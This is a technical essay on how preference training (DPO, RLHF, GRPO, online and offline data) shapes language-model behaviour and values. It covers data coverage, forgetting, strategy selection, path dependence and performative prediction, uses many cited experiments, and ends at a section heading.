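
Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF. They study the standard version of RLHF, which fits a reward model to the same stored comparisons. They leave methods that collect new judgements during training, such as online DPO, to future work.

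Their counterexample has three possible answers, and we can illustrate it with the bad novel. Suppose the starting model is again frank 10% of the time and vague otherwise, and never gives the third answer, which is to advise the user to pretend he hasn't read the book. The data then compare only vague answers with frank ones. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is still the one calculated earlier, frank 23% of the time and vague 77%.

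The DPO loss, however, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, and no pair in the dataset counts against the lie. A policy that answers vaguely 7.7% of the time, answers frankly 2.3% of the time, and recommends the lie the remaining 90% of the time has the same ratio and therefore the same loss.

The formal proof makes the stronger assumption that DPO also learns the absolute size of the rewards, up to a small error. Even then, the policy can give the third answer some probability. If the policy's implied reward for both known answers is too low by 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$, that probability is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. The reference policy never gives that answer, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

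RLHF avoids this because the policy writes answers during training. If it started recommending the lie, the lie would turn up among its samples and the KL penalty would apply. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. The data then need to cover only the policies within that distance. Writing $J$ for the KL-penalised objective and $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data, the guarantees are

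$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

and $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ is never the larger of the two constants. The limit on the reward is essential. A reward model that could give the lie an unlimited score would ruin RLHF in the same example, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

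Reward models can make mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Bai and colleagues' preference models scored a confident, subtly false explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". This may be because a researcher wrote the false answer by hand, while the preference models were trained only on text written by language models.

To test their explanation, Song and colleagues kept DPO's stored comparisons and added fresh samples from the current model. They used these samples, which nobody judged, only to compute the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. So on-policy sampling helps somewhat even when it creates no new comparisons, because it shows where the model has drifted. The hybrid method still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues accept that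 coverage may not fully explain online RLHF's advantage.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by proving that offline learning can succeed if the data cover a single policy, the optimal one. The method fits a model of the preferences and then adopts the policy that is optimal for that model. With rewards between 0 and 1, such a policy can make an answer at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which rules out the runaway lie. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee can be weak in practice. DPO seems to need global coverage more because it can reach policies outside this class than because it uses stored data.

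### What happens to the missing answers in practice?

Probabilities add up to one, so training on two answers can change the probability of a third. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability, and that the model starts out giving a vague answer 89% of the time, a frank one 10%, and one in favour of the lie 1%. DPO raises the frank answer's score and lowers the vague answer's by the same amount. If each of those scores changes by 1, the probabilities become 54% for the vague answer, 45% for the frank one and 1.6% for the one in favour of the lie. That last probability has risen by more than half, although the answer's score didn't change.

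Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 unrelated answers, half of them missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing half, however bad those answers were. Several groups have reported that in real language models, DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, and the lost probability has to go to answers outside the dataset.

Training on a fixed set of comparisons can also raise the probability of good answers that the set leaves out. In another simulation, the 100 possible answers shared 16 features, much as different wordings in a language model share parameters. The comparisons covered only 50 of the answers, not including the best one. Both DPO and online RL still made the best answer more likely, because it shared the features that won comparisons.

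The same mechanism could apply to values. If a model represents frankness as a matter of degree, comparisons that favor mildly frank answers over vague ones could make it blunter than any answer in the dataset. An auditor therefore can't rule out that training will produce a blunt model just because the dataset contains no blunt answers.

### When do outside answers work better than the model's own?

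Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy sampling helps depends on the model, although coverage theory gives a reason to expect it to help and the experiments in earlier sections mostly agree. They ran DPO on several models, always with UltraFeedback's prompts. In one condition the models trained on UltraFeedback's stored answers, and in the other each model trained on two answers per prompt that it had written at the start of the round. PairRM, a small preference model, judged all the pairs, including UltraFeedback's, so the conditions differed only in the source of the answers.

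The table gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points and corrected for answer length, after one round of training.

| Model at the start of the round | UltraFeedback's answers | Its own answers | Llama-3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | same as its own |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | +12.7 | +5.6 | +5.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +12.5 | +8.6 |
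| Zephyr-7B, after a round on its own answers | +8.5 | +5.5 | not tested |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), after SFT only | +0.2 | −1.6 | not tested |

Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers was three times as effective as training it on the answers stored in the dataset. For Zephyr, training on its own answers was only 0.4 times as effective, but it became the more effective option after a round of training on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF at Meta, while Zephyr had only been trained to imitate given answers.

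Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and seldom writes answers that match them, so it learns most from varied answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good answers and gains most from comparisons between high-quality ones.

They used Llama-3's answers to test whether variety and quality were the cause. For Zephyr these answers are off-policy, like UltraFeedback's, but they are less varied and of higher quality. If the main factor were whether Zephyr had written the answers, Llama-3's should have worked about as well as UltraFeedback's. Instead they did no better than Zephyr's own in the first round, and clearly beat UltraFeedback's in the second. That supports the explanation, but Zephyr's own answers beat Llama-3's by four points in the second round,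 so being on-policy may also have helped. The measure of variety is also rather indirect. It compares the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two answers in a pair, which doesn't show whether they differ in content or values.

Sun and colleagues use PairRM to compare a model's answers with the stored ones and tell which stage the model has reached. If its own answers win more than half the time, the model is in the second stage. Llama-3's answers won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After Zephyr's round of training on UltraFeedback, its answers won 66%. The test failed once, when Zephyr's answers won 58% after a round on its own answers but UltraFeedback's answers still helped it more. The stage also depends on the judge and the stored dataset, so a model can be in the first stage relative to one dataset and the second relative to another.

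### Bringing in a stance from outside

AlpacaEval measures general answer quality, but the argument about the first stage applies to values as well. Suppose only one in a million of a model's answers would advise asking the friend what sort of feedback he wants. Unless other training had made that advice more common, an online run with 10,000 comparisons on this question would have about a 2% chance of producing it even once, so the judge's opinion of it would almost certainly have no effect.

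If other models or people wrote the dataset, half of its pairs could contain the advice. If the judge's reward for the advice is 1 higher than for the alternatives and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the advice about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in Sun and colleagues' experiments, it gives the advice almost always. These figures show only how much the comparisons could change the model, because real training may stop well short of the optimum and DPO can lower the probability of winning answers as well as losing ones.

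Developers can introduce a stance more directly by taking every winner from an outside source and every loser from the current model. If the outside answers all take the stance and the model hardly ever does, nearly every pair is mixed, with the stance only in the winner. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, this version of online DPO is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty. In their tests on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval. The model's own samples contribute little to training here, so a stance it picks up can be attributed mainly to whoever wrote or selected the winning answers.

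Outside data may be needed only at the beginning. Once the model gives the advice 2% of the time, about one in 25 pairs of its own answers has one that gives it and one that doesn't, and an online run can start to reinforce the stance without outside data. Zephyr's scores followed a similar pattern. One round of training on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own answers raised its score from 8% to 33%, while two rounds on its own answers raised it only to 19%.

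## How does the starting model shape what self-sampled training reaches?

The starting model influences an online run because it writes the first answers that the judge compares, and because the KL penalty discourages the trained model from moving far from it. Several recent training recipes remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, but the first answers still come from the starting model.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for frank advice about the friend's novel, 1 for advice to ask the friend what sort of feedback he wants, and 0 for kind vagueness. The starting model is vague 88% of the time, frank 10% of the time, and recommends asking 2% of the time. With a KL penalty, the closed-form optimum multiplies the probabilities of both rewarded answers by the same factor, so frankness stays five times as common as asking. Without the penalty, always being frank, always recommending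 asking, and any mixture of the two get the same reward, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

### Which solution does training find without a penalty?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a theoretical answer for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the starting policy and $S$ the set of accepted answers. For any policy $q$ that gives only accepted answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

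where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the starting policy with the rejected answers removed and the rest rescaled. The last term does not depend on $q$, so the fully successful policy closest to the start is $p(\cdot \mid S)$ itself. In the example, it is frank 83% of the time and recommends asking 17% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent, even though the objective has no KL term.

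The conditions are strict. The possible policies must form an exponential family, which a neural network's policies generally don't, as the paper notes. Each update must also fit the reweighted distribution almost exactly, which small gradient steps don't do. If each kind of answer has its own adjustable score, a small step changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The judge rewards frankness and asking equally, but frankness starts out five times as common, so its score rises five times as fast, and the imbalance grows from there. By the time vagueness is down to 1%, the model is frank 98% of the time and recommends asking only 0.9% of the time, less often than at the start.

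The KL divergence from the starting policy is 2.12 for the 83/17 mixture, 2.30 for a model that is always frank, and 3.91 for one that always recommends asking. If training tends to stay close to the starting policy, it is therefore unlikely to produce the model that always recommends asking. But the first two figures are close, so we can't infer much from this tendency about whether the rarer answer survives.

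### Do real models stay close?

Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on correct answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. They then measured forgetting, the loss of accuracy on unrelated tests. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal of theirs.

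GRPO differs from imitation in that the current model writes the answers, and also in that it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences on the science questions:

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Movement from the start, and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce (imitates the model's own correct answers) | The current model | No | Small |
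| SimPO (a preference loss similar to DPO) | Other models, before training | Yes | Larger |
| SFT | Other models, before training | No | Larger |

The difference came from the source of the answers, and the wrong answers hardly mattered. But the offline answers were both fixed in advance and written by other models, so the table can't show which of the two caused the difference.

The team studied the link between distance and forgetting more closely in a toy task. A small network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different policies could score 100%. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. Across hundreds of runs, a curve based on KL divergence from the starting network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures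 of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

In the toy task, a network trained to imitate an RL-trained network's outputs matched its performance on both old and new tasks, within noise. Imitating labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. The results depended on the distribution the network learned to match, with little effect from the algorithm used to fit it. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this only for the toy network.

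### Is it enough to train on the starting model's own answers?

In related experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026, *Retaining by Doing*) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then checked what the models lost on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. In one extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after fine-tuning on a 70B model's solutions to the arithmetic puzzles. After GRPO on the same puzzles, it was 42.0%.

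Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the balance between gains on the new task and losses elsewhere about the same in every setting except Llama models trained to follow instructions. So the penalty cannot be the main reason these models stayed close to their starting points.

Chen and colleagues also tested fixed answers that came from the starting model instead of another model. In this condition, called Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, then trained for two passes to imitate the correct ones. The model moved a long way, although it should have hardly moved, because those correct answers are a sample from $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the closest successful policy in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to follow instructions, its KL divergence from the start was 52 after Self-SFT and 61 after imitating the 70B model, compared with 2.6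 after GRPO (with a small KL penalty). When it trained on general knowledge, it lost 35 points on other tasks after Self-SFT and 29 after imitating the 70B model.

Refreshing the answers during training limited forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass and imitates the correct ones. For two Qwen models, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. The likely reason is that a few sampled texts represent a whole distribution poorly. Repeated imitation makes those exact texts far more probable than they were, whereas new samples reflect the model's current distribution. If so, the starting model influences training step by step, through the answers of each successive version, and a single batch of its answers at the outset doesn't have the same effect.

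In another test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers generated during a GRPO run. These models gained slightly less than models trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the imitation result from the toy task.

### How far does this explanation hold?

How far a model moves from its starting point only partly predicts how much it forgets. Across Chen and colleagues' models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and some models that had moved further forgot less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses a different measure of drift, reports a small experiment in which two models drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%.

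Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to learn from larger teachers, varying who wrote the training text while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. The learning rate mattered far more than who wrote the text. At the lower of two rates, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate it fell by 11 to 14, whoever wrote the text. The result may not carry over to online DPO, because these students saw the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which is a much richer signal than a reward or a preference. It does suggest that some effects attributed to self-generated answers, in comparisons of RL with ordinary fine-tuning, come from smaller updates. A smaller finding bears more directly on values, because in some configurations students that trained on their own text picked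 up less of the teacher's style.

Training on self-generated answers also fails to prevent forgetting when a new task is quite different from earlier ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read both images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models lost earlier skills under RL too. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent the loss, and it slowed learning on new tasks. The penalty measures how much the model changes only on the current task's prompts, which indicates how its behaviour changes elsewhere only if the tasks are similar. A value that the training prompts never touch could likewise shift a good deal while the measured KL divergence stayed small.

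### One style takes over

Most studies of this kind start from models whose pretraining data is secret. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on public mathematics data. The data included up to three collections of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. The team then ran PPO on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer regardless of the solution's format.

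Training still converged on a single format. A 150M model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM style before it had finished its first pass through the problems. The format that took over was usually a good one, because in most runs it was also the one in which the starting model was most accurate.

It can be hard to predict which solution style RL will favor. Zhao and colleagues pretrained two models on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Before RL, the four-pass model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but PPO soon moved it to nearly all TinyGSM. The eight-pass model began with a similar split and was also more accurate in the TinyGSM style, yet PPO moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style. It ended up less accurate than the four-pass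 model and got worse towards the end of training.

Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of RL fine-tuning. The simple calculation about the friend's novel doesn't explain it. In that calculation, an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above average, and TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. Perhaps the additional passes made the other format improve faster during RL, which its initial share and accuracy wouldn't show. Anyone who had sampled the two models before RL and counted formats would have expected the same outcome from both. The prompts, reward and algorithm were also the same, so the difference came from the pretraining data.

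Other conditions also changed the result:

- **Model size.** A 1B model with the same pretraining mixture as a 150M model that settled on TinyGSM moved to ordinary prose instead, although prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM its more accurate one.
- **The KL penalty.** Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some prose solutions alive in a model that otherwise dropped them, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt. A penalty that does little to prevent forgetting can still preserve variety.
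- **Where each round begins.** In Expert Iteration, the model writes 64 solutions per problem and developers fine-tune the original model on the correct ones, then repeat with the improved model's solutions. This produced only a mild shift towards one format. Zhao and colleagues think the reason is that each round starts again from the original model, so earlier shifts don't build up in the parameters.

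### Choosing between strategies

One style doesn't always take over. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They taught one version of the model to work forwards through the operations and another to work backwards, and trained a third on both strategies, assigned to puzzles at random. They then trained each version with GRPO on longer puzzles.

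| Strategies taught before RL | Accuracy on short puzzles, before RL | Accuracy on long puzzles, before RL | Accuracy on long puzzles, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | 57% | 58% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | 25% | 51% |
| Both | about 80% | 47% | 96% |

All three versions scored about the same on short puzzles, but only the one with both strategies went on to solve nearly all the long ones. It learned to work forwards when a puzzle asked for the result and backwards when it asked for the starting number. In this experiment, RL never produced a strategy that fine-tuning had not already taught.

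The prompts then determined how often each strategy appeared. When the team made 75% or 90% of the puzzles the kind that suits working forwards, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model had learned which method suits which puzzle, but the totals alone could suggest that RL had given it a general preference for working forwards. Average changes in a value could mislead in the same way. If most of the prompts in a run came from professional writers, a model that becomes blunter on average may have learned to be blunt with them and gentle with everyone else.

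### Can training reach what the starting model never does?

If RL only selects among existing behaviours, the starting model limits what training can reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for such a limit using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts their starting models caught up and passed them. On one mathematics test, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The starting models also already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B. RL raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points, but with 64 attempts the starting model solved more distinct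 problems.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) says that whether this limit holds is still under active debate. The clearest evidence against the limit comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a long string to a single target letter. The reward depended only on the output format and the final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had, so it needed shortcuts, which were absent from pretraining. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

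The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because every rule was known, the team could check each step and confirm that the model was using valid shortcuts. The shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500.

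A model can reach such solutions because it doesn't have to find them all at once. Suppose a hard problem needs five shortcuts, and the starting model takes each one correctly 1% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts. On an easier problem that rewards a single shortcut, the model succeeds often enough for training to reinforce that shortcut. Once each shortcut has a 50% chance, all five succeed together about 3% of the time. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' run, 60% of the prompts were problems the model could solve without any shortcuts. A run can therefore reach answers that are missing from the starting model's samples, because each stage of training changes which answers the next one can sample.

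The shortcuts emerged, however, only if the pretraining data included several reductions in a row. A control model that had seen about as many reductions, but fewer of them in sequence, never reliably developed shortcuts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to chain several puzzles together. RL extended the models' ability to longer chains if fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without that fine-tuning, RL made no progress, even though the model could solve the individual puzzles.

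The algorithm mattered too. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that imitates the current model's successful answers and ignores its failures. GRPO also makes steps that are common in failures less likely. The model trained by imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid steps that had happened to appear in successful answers. Wrong answers made a large difference to what the model learned here, although they had made little difference to forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

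The result also held for a larger model with ordinary pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time and then applied GRPO. At four levels of difficulty that required shortcuts, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the version before GRPO rarely solved any within 1,024. The GRPO model also used one kind of shortcut that no demonstration had shown and no training problem had required.

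### From skills and formats to values

These studies measure skills and formats. Chen and colleagues' safety tests come closest to measuring values, but their results are included only in an average over many tasks. None of the experiments tracked a stance such as frankness during training, so applying the results to values is an inference, and it is more convincing for some values than for others.

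The findings about format probably transfer best. Zhao and colleagues' reward did not depend on format, much as a judge may have no preference between two tactful ways of handling the friend's novel. In such cases the starting model and the training process determine the result, and one option may crowd out the other without anyone having chosen it. A judge who cares about a value, unlike an automatic checker that ignores style, can favor the response that reflects it in every mixed pair, so the starting model may mainly affect how long the change takes.

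The evidence for a limit on skills is harder to apply. A difficult proof may be out of reach because the model can't do one of the steps, but a model pretrained on web text has seen people be frank, evasive, stern and kind, and can usually write in any of these ways when prompted. It more likely lacks the habit of writing that way unprompted. Abdulsalam and colleagues' result suggests that training could also combine familiar habits into a stance the starting model almost never takes, such as asking what feedback the friend wants, praising one chapter and then being blunt about the plot. The combinations that emerged would depend on which parts the judge had rewarded earlier in the run.

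## Can the same inputs and method end in different values?

Zhao and colleagues' two models settled on different solution styles because they had different pretraining data. The cause is harder to identify if runs with the same starting model, prompts, judge and settings produce different values. This is path dependence, meaning that the final model depends on the order of events or on chance, such as which answers the model happened to sample and how the judge decided close calls.

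A random-number generator makes the random choices in a training run, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. Repeating a run with the same seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic would produce the same model. Developers don't choose a seed for the values it leads to. If a run with a new seed but the same judge and prompts produces a franker model, the difference is due to chance.

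Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define the term more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They separate several properties that don't have to occur together. Repeated runs may spread out evenly or fall into distinct clusters. A small deliberate change early in training may matter even if random seeds do not. It may or may not be possible to predict the finished model's behaviour from a half-trained one. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is.

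The basic test is to repeat a run with several seeds and measure the same value, such as frankness, in each finished model. The spread between models has to exceed the measurement error. If a model is frank half the time, its score over 1,000 answers has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so scores of 50% and 65% reflect a real difference between two models. Researchers also need to repeat runs on a fixed dataset, because the seed still changes the order of the data and sometimes the initial values of some parameters. Only the extra spread in the on-policy runs can come from the model generating its own training data.

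### An urn as a model of self-sampling

Pólya's urn is a simple model of this feedback. The urn starts with one ball marked "frank" and one marked "vague". Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Each draw stands for an answer the model samples, and each added ball stands for an update that makes answers of that kind more likely.

The probability that the first ten draws are all frank is

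$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11}$$

Every other split is equally likely. For $n$ draws, any particular sequence with $k$ frank balls has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly $k$ frank balls is $1/(n+1)$. After ten draws, each of the eleven splits from 0–10 to 10–0 has probability $1/11$.

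As the draws continue, the share of frank balls in each urn settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. One stance or the other therefore ends up above 90% in a fifth of runs. The average over many runs is still 50%, so the average alone would show no change.

A fixed dataset with equal numbers of frank and vague answers has no such spread, since every full pass through it contains the same 50:50 split. Ten answers drawn from it at random, with replacement, are all frank or all vague only 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for the urn. With more draws, the share of frank answers approaches 50% in every run.

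Early draws matter most in the urn. The stance drawn first ends up in the majority 75% of the time. After 100 draws, the share of frank balls typically differs from its final value by less than five percentage points, however long the process continues. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind, each added ball changes the shares far less, and fewer than one run in 100,000 ends with a stance above 90%. A lower learning rate similarly makes each update smaller, so it should reduce the role of chance in training.

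### Where the urn misleads

The urn adds a ball after every draw, so it describes a model that imitates all its own answers without scoring them. GRPO reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the average for its group. If frank and vague answers all earn the same reward, the model doesn't change, even if seven out of eight answers happen to be frank.

Exact ties are common when an automatic checker awards 0 or 1, but a reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score. If its scores don't depend on frankness, other features, such as tone or length, determine whether a frank answer scores higher than a vague one. Which one wins is then close to random, and training reinforces the winner's frankness or vagueness along with everything else in the answer.

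These coin flips can add up. Suppose each kind of answer has its own adjustable score and there is no KL penalty. With groups of two, each mixed pair moves the log-odds of frankness, $\log(p/(1-p))$, up or down by a fixed amount, say 0.02. After 2,500 mixed pairs, the standard deviation across runs is $0.02 \times \sqrt{2500} = 1$. If the model started out frank half the time, in about a third of runs it would now be frank less than 27% or more than 73% of the time. Unlike in the urn, the steps don't shrink as training continues. The drift slows only because a model that strongly favors one kind of answer produces fewer mixed pairs.

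With enough mixed pairs, a consistent preference outweighs the coin flips, because the average shift it causes grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. The table gives the number of mixed pairs at which the average shift equals one standard deviation of the scatter.

| How often frankness wins a mixed pair | Mixed pairs needed |
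|---|---|
| 50.5% | about 10,000 |
| 52% | about 620 |
| 60% | 24 |
| 73% | about 4 |

If the judge clearly favours frankness, chance has little effect on the direction of change. If the preference is only 52% and just 2% of answers take the preferred stance, the model would have to generate about 16,000 pairs on such questions to produce 620 mixed ones. Many runs would end before that, and chance would largely determine their outcome.

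### The case for a single outcome

The KL-regularised objective has only one optimum, $\pi^*$, which depends on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$. A run that drifts away from $\pi^*$ by chance scores lower on the objective, so further training should bring it back. If all runs reached the optimum, they would end with the same values.

A similar argument applies to online DPO. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the run can sample every relevant answer, the same policy minimises the DPO loss whichever pairs the run samples. Self-sampling would then affect how quickly the model learns but not which policy it eventually learns.

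Real runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, and the pull towards it can be weak. Suppose the judge scores frank and non-frank answers equally, the reference policy is frank half the time, and chance has reduced the trained policy's rate of frank answers to 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty then favours frankness as much as an extra reward of 0.46 would, but the correction is slow because only about 2% of pairs contain both kinds of answer. With $\beta = 0.001$, the lower of the two values in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the equivalent reward is only 0.0046. In recipes with no KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back towards frankness.

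Online DPO has a built-in correction, because its update is larger when the judge's choice contradicts the model's current ranking. At $\beta = 0.1$, after the log-odds of frankness have drifted by 2 from the reference, an update against the drift has a weight of 0.55 and an update that continues it has a weight of 0.45. This slows the drift, but individual runs still fluctuate considerably.

A fixed reward model that overrates soothing answers does so in every run, so all runs have the same misguided optimum. The flaw alone therefore doesn't undermine the argument for a single outcome. Chance matters if the flaw concerns answers that the model being trained rarely gives. One run may find an overrated type of answer and produce it more and more often, while another stops before finding it. If developers retrain the reward model during the run, as Anthropic did in its weekly updates, early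 answers also affect how it scores later ones.

### What theory says about models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the study of models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and analyse what happens if developers keep retraining on the latest data:

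$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues also study retraining one gradient step at a time, ignoring how each step will change future data. Online DPO does the same when it applies a stop-gradient to sampling, so it would plausibly end up at a stable policy.

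Their main theorem gives conditions under which there is exactly one stable model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction and so has a single minimum. Its gradient must change gradually, at a rate of at most $L$, as the parameters or data change. The data must also respond weakly to the model, by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in $\theta$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. Under these conditions, retraining erases differences between starting models and the effects of early chance events.

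Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retrained models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Language models don't meet the conditions, since a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. They therefore have no guarantee of reaching a single result, but this doesn't show that runs will diverge.

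In a finite-sample version of the theorem, runs end up close to the stable point instead of exactly on it. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so this version offers no practical assurance for language.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model influences its data strongly. Suppose that in each round a fraction $\lambda$ of the training text comes from the current model, and the rest from an outside source with distribution $P^*$. If $P_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, and each round fits its data perfectly, then

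$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

With 90% self-generated text, 12% of the initial gap remains after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50. A small but steady outside signal therefore overcomes the model's strong influence on itself. With only self-generated text ($\lambda = 1$), the model stays at its starting point, which shows that the urn's spread comes entirely from finite sampling. Every policy is stable under pure self-imitation, so nothing corrects a chance deviation.

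The correction is much slower if training keeps all the old data, as the urn keeps all its balls. In Hardt's formula for this case, the gap shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$ when one-tenth of the data comes from outside and the rest is self-generated. If one in ten of the balls added to the urn came from an evenly split outside source, more than half of the lead from the first draw would remain, on average, after 1,000 draws.

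These formulas describe imitation, so they apply to preference training only by analogy. The judge could serve as the outside source, since its preferences don't come from the model being trained, but only for values on which it has a preference. For other values, the KL penalty would have to keep runs from diverging.

### What happens when researchers repeat a run?

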